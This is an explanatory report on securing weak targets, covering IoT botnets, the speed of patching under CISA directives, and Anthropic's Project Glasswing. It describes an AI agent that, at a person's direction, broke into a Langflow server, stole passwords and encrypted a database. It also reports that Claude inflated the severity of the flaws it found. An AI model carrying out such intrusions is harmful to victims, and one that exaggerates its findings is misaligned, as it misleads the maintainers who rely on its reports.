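If an attacker can reach every vulnerable camera and needs only 100,000 of them for a useful botnet, such a botnet becomes impossible after a little more than seven years of perfect compliance. If one camera in five doesn't comply, it remains possible indefinitely.

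On these assumptions, about two thirds of the cameras in British homes would still predate the April 2024 rules, while about 13% of those in California would predate that state's law, which is almost seven years old. The last European cameras sold before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply would go out of use in December 2035. Actual lifespans vary, and some devices will stay plugged in for much longer than eight years.

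A camera supported for five years and used for eight gets no new patches in its last three years. Even if every camera in the country complied with the five-year minimum, 375,000 of the million would be out of support at any time. A longer minimum would reduce that number, but it would also raise manufacturers' costs and might lead some to leave the market, which would end support for their devices sooner.

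Governments could pay people to replace old devices. Replacing all million cameras on the day the law took effect, at $40 each, would cost $40 million, and much of that would go to owners whose cameras would never have been infected. If 1% are infected at a given moment, replacing only those would cost $400,000, but other cameras would become infected later, and somebody would first have to find the infected ones. Internet providers are in the best position to do that.

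### An experiment on cleaning infected homes

Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider received daily lists of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks computer abuse. When an address belonged to one of its ordinary home customers, the provider could put the connection in a "walled garden", a quarantine that blocked all of the internet except 41 sites. These included sites for security software, webmail and online banking, and a forum for elderly people. Anyone who tried to visit another site saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it.

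Customers could leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done, and the provider restored the connection at once without checking. After two more quarantines within 30 days, they lost this option and had to ask staff for help. The provider released everyone after 30 days, even if they had done nothing.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned newly detected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They then watched for signs of Mirai in Shadowserver's lists, decoy devices that attract attacks, and traffic to unused internet addresses.

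| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Two weeks later, 37 of 40 quarantined customers were no longer infected, compared with roughly 32 of 43 who received no notice. Quarantine left about 18 fewer households infected per hundred. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the true benefit could be much larger or smaller. Email made no measurable difference.

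An infected device can disappear from the data because it is switched off or quarantined. The researchers therefore watched for another 21 days and counted a customer as still infected if any sign of Mirai returned. This rule changed the status of 15% of all customers in the study. Some of them had probably cleaned their devices, only for the devices to be reinfected, so the rule may understate how many customers succeeded.

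People did surprisingly well without any help. In the group without notice, about 37% of infections appeared only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Mirai is stored only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. But a restart doesn't change a weak password, and when the researchers infected real devices in a laboratory and cleaned them, new infections arrived within minutes.

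That didn't happen in most homes. Before the randomised experiment, the provider had quarantined 97 other customers, without random assignment, using an older version of the message, and 88% were clean within 14 days. Only five of the 97 (5%) showed signs of infection again in the five months after the researchers stopped tracking the first clean-up. Çetin and colleagues could not find a satisfactory explanation for the difference between homes and the laboratory.

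Customers didn't follow the instructions especially well either. In 76 telephone interviews, some told the researchers they had run antivirus software on their computer to clean an infected camera. Perhaps some unplugged the camera for good, or reset the router, closing the route the attacker had used. The clearer message written for the randomised experiment did not perform measurably better than the old one. People may have acted because they lost their internet connection.

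A provider can quarantine only the infected customers it knows about. At this provider, monitoring unused addresses detected around 150 infected customers a day, while Shadowserver's lists contained only about a tenth as many. Better detection might therefore achieve more than a better message to customers.

Providers also have weak incentives to do any of this. The provider pays for the quarantine system and for handling calls from angry customers, while most of the benefit goes to whichever website the botnet would have attacked next. This provider didn't even quarantine customers of its own cheaper brand. If many providers had to quarantine infected homes, none would lose customers to a rival that didn't. A regulator would still have to protect people who depend on their connection for medical alarms or emergency calls.

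### Newer botnets and government clean-ups

Botnets have grown since Mirai, and some no longer depend on default passwords. In June 2025 the FBI warned the public about BADBOX 2.0, a botnet made up largely of cheap TV boxes. Criminals had infected some of the boxes before anyone bought them and others through apps that owners installed during set-up. When Google sued the alleged operators a month later, it put the number of infected devices at more than 10 million. A unique password doesn't help if the box arrives infected, and switching the box off doesn't remove malicious software that is part of the system it loads at startup.

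In the third quarter of 2025, an attack from Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices, reached 29.7 terabits per second, according to the internet company Cloudflare. That is almost 50 times the traffic that hit Krebs's website in 2016. Kimwolf, a botnet mostly of unofficial Android TV boxes, had infected more than two million devices by January 2026, according to Krebs. In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted the servers behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets.

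Taking down the servers stops the attacker from controlling the devices, at least for a while, but the devices remain vulnerable. Some governments have therefore removed malware from the devices remotely. In December 2023 the FBI used a botnet's own control channel to delete malware from hundreds of American routers, most of them too old to receive updates. The Chinese-linked group Volt Typhoon had been using the routers to hide its access to power, water and communications networks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Weeks later the FBI cleaned a set of routers that Russian military intelligence had been using for espionage.

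Canada did something similar through its intelligence service, CSIS. Justice Catherine Kane of the Federal Court granted a warrant on 1 May 2024 against two botnets controlled by foreign adversaries, and renewed it that August. The public learned of the warrant only when the court released an edited ruling in June 2026. Schmitz (2026), in *Federal Court discloses first decision on cyber ‘threat reduction measures’*, calls it the first cyber warrant of its kind.

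The warrant let CSIS alter or destroy the botnets' data on infected servers, home-office routers, doorbells, cameras and televisions in Canada, and disconnect the devices from the botnets. Without the warrant, the agency would probably have committed a crime, since the law generally forbids changing data on other people's devices. Narcity's *Canada's spy service received judge's OK to target malware-infected devices* reports that a CSIS official told the court the botnets posed "imminent risks" because their operators could use them to probe and disrupt critical infrastructure. A hijacked doorbell helps attackers hide because its traffic looks like traffic from an ordinary home.

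Kane barred CSIS from seeking the owners' identities or intercepting what they were saying, and required it to destroy any personal data it picked up by accident. Each authorisation lasted 120 days. It isn't clear whether CSIS ever told the owners. To support its application, the agency had also collected internet addresses without a warrant, weeks after Canada's Supreme Court ruled that people can reasonably expect such addresses to stay private.

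An owner who isn't told about an infection will keep using the same vulnerable router. In the American operations, the FBI removed the malicious software but left the underlying weaknesses, and a restart could undo its protective changes. The Hacker News concludes that owners still have to retire old equipment and secure the rest. They do, but the Mirai experiment gives reason to doubt that a polite message will persuade them. A secret clean-up makes most sense as an emergency measure against a botnet that is about to do serious damage. For routine infections, quarantine by an internet provider is better supported by evidence and alerts the owner.

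### What restricting AI could change

Criminals built Mirai years before chatbots could write code, so restricting AI users would have done nothing to stop it. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that novice techniques were enough to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet. The routers in the FBI and CSIS cases had the same kinds of weaknesses (default passwords, missed updates and expired support), so restricting AI users would probably have done little against those attacks either.

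AI could matter more as the password laws take effect. An attacker who can no longer log in with a factory password needs a flaw in the device's software, and AI models have made flaws much cheaper to find. Suppose a botnet operator expects to earn $1 from each infected camera and can reach 20,000 units of one camera model. If a specialist would charge $30,000 to find a flaw and write the code to exploit it, the operator leaves those cameras alone. If an AI model cuts the cost to $2,000, the attack makes a profit of $18,000. A restriction on AI use that pushed the cost back above $20,000 would protect these cameras again, but it wouldn't protect a camera model with two million reachable units, which would be worth attacking even at the specialist's price.

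So restricting AI users should help the owners of less common devices most, much as it would help the users of obscure browser extensions. But the protection lasts only as long as the restriction. If an unrestricted AI model with the same skill appears a year later, owners will have thrown away an eighth of the old cameras in the earlier example, and the rest will be as easy to attack as they would have been without the delay, unless somebody has updated them.

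The year is more useful for devices that still receive updates. A manufacturer can use a capable AI model to search its own software, fix the flaws it finds and send the patch to every camera before criminals can run the same search. The European rule on updates will make this possible for more devices after December 2027, provided manufacturers look for flaws instead of waiting for reports. A manufacturer that has gone out of business can't use the time.

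Insecure home devices may also weaken restrictions on AI. AI companies rely partly on internet addresses to enforce bans on users and blocks on countries. Someone who routes requests through a hijacked router can look like an ordinary home customer, as the foreign operators did in Canada. Identity checks would be harder to fool this way than location blocks. Cleaning up home devices would make it harder for banned users to hide this way, so AI companies have some interest in helping internet providers do it.

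## How fast known flaws are patched

When a software maker releases a patch, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The best figures on whether organisations patch in time cover the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) cites a CISA estimate that attackers were using fewer than 4% of all known flaws. An organisation that can fix only a few flaws should therefore start with those in the catalog.

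### What Verizon measured

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers about 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The last two rows of the table come from Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an analysis by Qualys. Qualys is a security company that gave Verizon more than a billion patching records.

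| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a KEV flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| KEV flaws the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Median time to close one instance | 9 days | 9 days |

The first row counts a flaw only if an organisation has fixed it on every affected machine. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) reports that organisations left 16% of KEV flaws untouched in 2025, up from 12%. They must have fixed the remaining 58% on only some machines. The unfixed machines can be enough for an attacker, as they were in the 3AM attack.

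An instance is one flaw on one machine, which is why the table can contain both 43 days and nine. Suppose a school has a flaw on 20 computers, and its technician patches 19 of them after nine days and the last after 43. The school was exposed for 43 days even though the typical computer was patched in nine. Sistany adds that the nine-day median covers only instances that somebody closed, so it can stay the same while more machines go unpatched.

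Organisations don't seem to have made less effort. The median organisation had 11 KEV flaws to fix in one year and 16 in the next, as CISO Platform, a site for security managers, also reports. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 both come to about four, a typical organisation may have finished as many as before while its list got longer. (This is rough, because it applies an overall percentage to a median.)

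Qualys's records show a similar pattern. The number of KEV instances rose 78%, from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025. Based on the shares still open after 28 days, organisations closed about 216 million instances within that time in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. That is an increase of nearly 60%, which was smaller than the growth in instances.

Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools of the usual kind can't close the gap, and quotes Verizon's suggestion that patching by humans may have a "speed of light". That conclusion seems premature. In the same records, organisations patched faster in 2023 and again in 2024, then had one bad year. Some of the extra instances may come from Qualys monitoring more machines. Qualys also promotes automated patching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people can't keep up.

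AI models that are very good at finding flaws can't have caused the slowdown. Verizon's breach data end on 31 October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until the following April. Such models will probably make the list of flaws even longer. AI is also getting better at writing patches, but Sistany argues that most of the work is in checking that a patch doesn't break anything, adapting it to older versions and finding a time to install it. Sistany presents this as an argument that still needs testing. It seems right for a school, where the patch usually exists already but nobody has had time to install it.

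Weak targets probably do worse than the organisations in Verizon's data, many of which pay a company to look for flaws. Bitsight, the security-rating company where Edwards works, scans the whole internet from outside. In 2023 it found that organisations took about 175 days to fix half of the KEV flaws it detected. This isn't directly comparable with Verizon's 43 days, because Bitsight sees only systems that face the internet and tracked about a fifth of the catalog. But it also found that organisations with fewer employees fix flaws more slowly, and that educational organisations are both highly exposed and slow to fix flaws. An unusually high number of them still had a 2012 flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites.

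### Attacks that come before the patch

Even an organisation that installs every patch immediately is exposed to attacks that come before the patch. Time to exploitation is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack that uses the flaw, and it is negative if the attack comes first. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, puts the average at minus seven days. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes the same number to Qualys, so one of the two companies probably got the estimate from the other.

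Prompt patching can still prevent many attacks when the average time from patch to attack is negative, because the average can hide a lot of variation. Suppose attackers use two flaws 55 days before a patch exists and eight others five days after. The average is minus seven days, yet an organisation that patches within four days would be safe from attacks on eight of the ten. The average also covers only flaws that attackers have used, which are a small minority.

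Until a patch comes out for the other two flaws, both zero-days, a school that patches within an hour is no safer than one that never patches. In the meantime, the school can rely on its other barriers or take the server off the internet. The wait can be long if the software's maker is slow to write a patch, as volunteers who maintain open-source programs sometimes are. Restricting access to AI has an advantage here because it can reduce the number of attackers able to find new flaws.

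Once a patch is out, how quickly people install it matters a great deal. On 28 April 2026, cPanel, which makes a program that hosting companies use to manage their customers' websites, patched a flaw in that program about 28 hours after confirming a report of it, according to the company's *CVE-2026-41940*. In mid-April, before the patch existed, one hosting company had found around 30 attempts to exploit the flaw, the earliest from 23 February. After the patch came out, ransomware hit thousands of machines, according to HostingAdvice's *Nearly 9,000 Hosts Are Seeing Ransomware on Their cPanels Right Now*.

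The 30 attempts are only those one company noticed, so the true number of early attacks was probably higher. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if few attackers know about a flaw at first and the rest learn where to look from the patch. A small organisation is more likely to be a victim of these later attackers, and fast patching protects it from them.

### Deadlines and warnings

Governments can try to speed up patching by ordering it. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a November 2021 directive, set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog and required federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in it. Agencies usually had two or three weeks, or up to six months for some older flaws. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the directive didn't penalise those that missed a deadline.

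Edwards found that agencies bound by the directive fixed 63% more KEV flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the agencies fixed only 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations. The directive may not explain the whole gap, because federal agencies are large and large organisations patch faster anyway.

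Changes over time are more informative, since an agency's size doesn't change much in two years. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (2023) that the share of KEV flaws open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's free scanning service but had no deadline. If the agencies would have improved by 31% without the directive, the directive reduced the remaining share by another 59%. However, CISA was judging its own programme, and the post doesn't give either group's starting share. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on patching, found little data for studying the effects of such mandates.

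The 31% matters too, because those organisations were told about their flaws but didn't have to act. The best evidence that warnings work on their own comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic. The flaw, which became public in April 2014, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords. About three weeks later, Durumeric and colleagues (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014) looked for servers that were still vulnerable and identified who ran their networks. They randomly divided these contacts into two groups and emailed one immediately and the other later.

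Researchers emailed warnings about the Heartbleed flaw to a randomly chosen group of organisations with vulnerable servers. After eight days, patching had reached 39.5% in that group and 26.8% in the unwarned group. Because the groups were random, greater care among the recipients can't explain the difference. The warnings produced about one extra fix for every eight sent, which is a good result for an email. But most of the warned servers were still vulnerable, and some organisations never caught up. Nine years later, Edwards found that organisations fixed Heartbleed by CISA's deadline in 0.44% of cases.

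In the Mirai experiment on home devices, by contrast, emails made no measurable difference. The people who received the Heartbleed warnings ran networks professionally, while the owner of an infected camera may not know that it runs software. The Mirai groups, with about 40 households each, were also too small to reliably detect an improvement of 13 percentage points. A small clinic is probably somewhere in between, because it can't do much with a technical warning itself but may have an IT provider who can.

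### The three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 directive with a new one, BOD 26-04. One of the reasons in the announcement by CISA (2026) is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Agencies no longer work to much the same deadline for every new KEV flaw. They have to ask four questions, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists:

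- Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives a deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers. Four rules summarize these deadlines.

| Criteria met | Deadline |
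|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| In the KEV catalog only, or any two except automation with total control | 14 days |
| Reachable only, automatable only, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next major upgrade |

If a flaw in the three-day group is in the catalog and gives total control, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was applied.

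The server at the invented school is exposed to the internet, and the attack on it gives total control. If an attacker can also automate every step, the server meets three criteria, and under these rules the technician would have three days to patch it, even if the flaw isn't in the catalog. If he takes the server off the internet, he would have 60 days. If criminals then start using the flaw elsewhere and CISA lists it, the deadline would drop back to three days and he would also have to look for intruders. So the rules give him an incentive to disconnect a server that doesn't need to be online, which was one of the two most effective measures in the insurance studies on baseline security.

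The directive also lets agencies delay many patches. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of instances fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. A school technician with 500 open instances and the same mix would have five urgent ones and could leave more than 300 until the next upgrade. Knowing which flaws can wait may help a weak target more than a deadline does.

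CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it thought agencies could meet the longer limit, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*. Several specialists doubt that they can. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog and co-wrote the favourable 2023 assessment, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could do it. The doubt is reasonable, because agencies often missed the older one-week deadline.

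Agencies may also have trouble answering the questions. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), they must determine for themselves whether a machine is reachable, but CISA publishes the answers to the other three questions for every flaw. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, counts ratings for only 45.8% of flaws, so an agency that relied on CISA alone would have to judge more than half of all flaws itself. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings.

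The directive does little about zero-days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

AI could also reduce the work that the directive saves. Whether an attacker can automate every step depends on the tools available, and a capable AI model may handle steps that used to need a person. If every flaw became automatable, none would qualify for the bottom row of the table, and the 60% that the large agency could have left until the next upgrade would all be due within 60 days. New rules from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, already require suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the supplier has evidence otherwise (FedRAMP, 2026).

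The new deadlines apply to agencies from 7 December 2026, so any evidence on whether they work will come in 2027. FedRAMP's rules for cloud suppliers take effect the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Schools and clinics don't have to follow the directive, though CISA is urging state and local governments to adopt something similar, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Schools and clinics could still benefit if they use the same cloud services as a federal agency and the supplier patches all its customers' systems together.

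### An AI agent that used old flaws

The Jadepuffer attack, which the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026, depended on flaws that defenders already knew about. People started an AI agent, which then carried out much of the attack. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Paganini, 2026), the agent broke into a server, collected passwords, moved to a second system and encrypted a database there, trying another method when one failed.

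The first server ran Langflow, a free tool for building applications with AI models. One of its functions let anyone run code on the server without logging in. CISA had already put this flaw in the KEV catalog, as Sysdig notes. The agent also used a second documented flaw, which has an official number from 2021, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)*. The Langflow flaw would meet all four of CISA's new criteria because it was in the catalog, the server was reachable from the internet, the attack could be automated, and the agent could run any code. A federal agency would have three days to fix it.

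Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that a colleague at the security company Expel considered the person directing the agent unskilled. The attacker kept no key for unlocking the victim's files and gave no bitcoin address for the ransom. This made the attack worse for the victim, because the data could have been recovered only from a backup, not by paying.

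Restricting AI users might have stopped this attacker, who failed to ask for money properly and so might not have had the skill to get into a second system without the agent. But the restriction would have to cover every model that can exploit a documented flaw, which is much easier than finding a new one. Patching the Langflow server would have closed that way in to all attackers, whatever model they used. The attacker might then have found another unpatched server, so patching this one protects its owner more than it reduces the total number of attacks.

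Sysdig later linked the same operator to much improved tools, so the early mistakes are a poor guide to what such attackers will be able to do.

### Updates by hosting companies

Most schools have a website whose software needs patches, though hardly any run Langflow. According to Sistany, organisations at every skill level leave 60% to 70% of KEV flaws open after seven days. A small organisation can patch faster if a hosting company installs the patches for it.

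Whether a PHP update gets installed depends largely on who maintains the server. With shared hosting, a company keeps hundreds of customers' sites on one machine and usually maintains PHP for all of them, so customers can be safe without knowing what PHP is. A customer who rents a whole server normally has to install the update or pay somebody to do it.

Updates by hosting companies can reach far more machines than Verizon's figures suggest. After the April flaw in its software, cPanel reported that more than 98% of servers worldwide were running an updated version. Two large hosting companies, Namecheap and HostGator, patched their systems within the weekend, according to HostingAdvice. The 98% figure doesn't show how long slower companies took, and it includes servers that criminals had broken into before the update. Even so, it is far higher than the 26% of KEV flaws that organisations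 fully fixed in 2025.

However, hosting companies don't update everything. In July 2026, a pair of flaws in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, let attackers run their own code on some sites. Canadian Web Hosting, which describes the flaws in *wp2shell WordPress RCE*, checked and patched thousands of WordPress sites on its shared servers. Cloudways uses a "shared responsibility model" and doesn't offer fully managed WordPress hosting, according to *How We Protected Our Customers from the wp2shell WordPress Core RCE (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026). This difference can determine whether anybody installs the next urgent patch, but a small organisation choosing between hosts may not notice it.

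Programs that update themselves solve the same problem without a hosting company, but a bad update can stop a machine from working. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Suppose waiting to install a patch adds a 0.1% chance of a break-in that would cost a school $400,000, and one update in 50 goes wrong and costs it $5,000 in lost work. Waiting costs $400 on average and updating at once costs $100, so the school should let its computers update themselves. For a hospital that would lose $100,000 if a bad update stopped a scanner, updating at once costs $2,000 on average, so it would do better to test the patch first and keep the scanner off the internet in the meantime.

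Automatic and hosted updates also can't help machines that their makers no longer support, such as many old home devices, or machines that everybody has forgotten. The educational organisations with a PHP flaw from 2012 had more than a decade to install the patch. They may need somebody to find the servers and switch them off more than they need a faster way to patch.

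## Project Glasswing: limited release so that defenders can fix flaws first

Automatic updates help only after somebody has found a flaw and written a patch. With Project Glasswing, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview that began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic tried to speed up both jobs before attackers had equally good tools. The project is the clearest attempt so far to combine the two strategies, because Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to use for hardening. By November the project had found flaws much faster than anybody could fix them.

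### Who got the model

Anthropic judged in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and it didn't yet have safeguards that could stop people from misusing such a model.

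The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, or supplied software that governments and companies rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still negotiating its terms of access.

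Open-source software needed separate help. Anyone can read and reuse its code, and large companies build it into their products, but the people who maintain it are often volunteers. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation, welcomed the free access to Mythos for maintainers because the best security tools had gone to organisations with large budgets. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, shared among all participants, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to get known flaws patched. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objected that "credits are not maintainers", since a project can use them only if it already has people to do the work. In March, a group of companies including Anthropic,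 Google and OpenAI had already given $12.5 million to help maintainers sort and fix incoming reports, according to the Atlantic Council.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Partners search their own code and mostly keep the results private. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and publishes a dashboard that tracks those flaws from one stage to the next (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures below come from Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

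| Stage | What happens | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A Claude model flags a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Review | An outside security firm tries to reproduce it | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmation | The firm decides that it is real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Private report | The maintainer receives a description | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledgement | The maintainer replies | 1,451 | 3,635 |
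| Patch | The maintainer releases a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Installation | Users install the fix | Not counted | Not counted |

The number of projects that had received a report rose from 281 to 680. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. The other 1,862 were among the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws duplicated known ones, and Anthropic says that many are waiting because it and the firms lack capacity.

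A public notice normally comes after the patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that users have time to update. By November, the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software had 733 official identifiers, the reference numbers used in such notices. A flaw can have two identifiers, so the number of flaws is lower.

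Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. But the number of reports had tripled, so the number of flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic added about 150 reports a week and maintainers released about 23 patches a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. Some of these flaws may never need a patch, because the maintainer considers them harmless.

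### Why patches are slow

In its 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count. Most reports were still inside the 90-day period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing patches. And the people receiving the reports already had too much to do.

The November figures weaken the first explanation. By then, maintainers had known about the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The share would be somewhat higher if some of the 1,596 were duplicates. Unannounced patches could still account for part of the shortfall, but the shortage of people looks like the main cause.

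Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer who handled one at a time would fix about six in 90 days. If ten arrived together, four would still be open when the details became public at the end of that period.

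Slower reporting has a drawback too, because maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had probably found at least some of these independently, and a criminal could have done the same.

Companies that own their code have fixed flaws much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for one version of its Firefox browser. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, so a good deal of hardening didn't depend on the restricted model. Anthropic says these businesses were faster largely because they were repairing their own code,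 while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers.

By 8 October Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That day it tried to get around its review backlog by launching OSS Scanner, which sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up, with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

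One of the projects that joined was curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports of security flaws in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what they found after checking all of them:

- 5 were security flaws, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was wrong in a dangerous way, because the suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about

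Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, thought the reports were good but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. They were also far too long. Many included a proposed patch, but people usually had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the problems were still open two weeks later. Stenberg thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part if future findings are as trivial. Curl may not be typical, since its maintainers had already dealt with earlier findings from Mythos and recently raised their standard for calling something a security flaw. A neglected project might have more serious flaws, but it would also have fewer people to check 45 reports.

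### Patch the Planet

OpenAI began a rival programme, Patch the Planet, in June with the security company Trail of Bits. It addresses the same problem as Project Glasswing but provides more labour. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws, check the findings before maintainers see them, and help write and test the patches. Trail of Bits says each chosen project gets an engineer for a full week.

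In the first week the engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl and the programming languages Python and Go. Maintainers accepted 37 of their patches, and more than 30 projects had joined by the time Trail of Bits published *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The engineers found hundreds of real bugs that week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, so most of the repair work was still to come here too. These figures are early and self-reported, and they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's count because some of the patches added tests or tools rather than fixing flaws.

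They do allow a rough estimate of the cost of fixing the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. If an engineer gets two patches accepted a week, as in that first week, works 46 weeks a year and costs $300,000 a year, fixing 4,460 flaws would take one engineer nearly 50 years and cost about $15 million. The real figure could be several times higher, since some flaws are much harder to fix than others and maintainers still have to review every patch. But it is small next to the $135 million in credits that Anthropic has offered, which suggests that paying more people to write patches would now do more good than paying for more scans.

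### How much outsiders can check

On 8 June the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Mythos was finding many flaws, some dangerous, but almost none had a patch, and Anthropic would not release the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

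Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have a patch would endanger them, so the public evidence always lags behind the model. It does publish a fingerprint, calculated from the full description, of each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the fingerprint, but when Anthropic releases the description, anybody can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This prevents Anthropic from inventing past discoveries, but it doesn't show that a flaw is serious.

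Schneier's complaint about patches has held up better than the comparison with other models. Anthropic's May update, which Schneier was criticising, included results suggesting that Mythos was better. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. But Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

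The model seems to exaggerate how serious its findings are. Garrity found that, among published flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This matters for weak targets as well as for Anthropic's reputation, because a maintainer with little time needs to know which report to read first.

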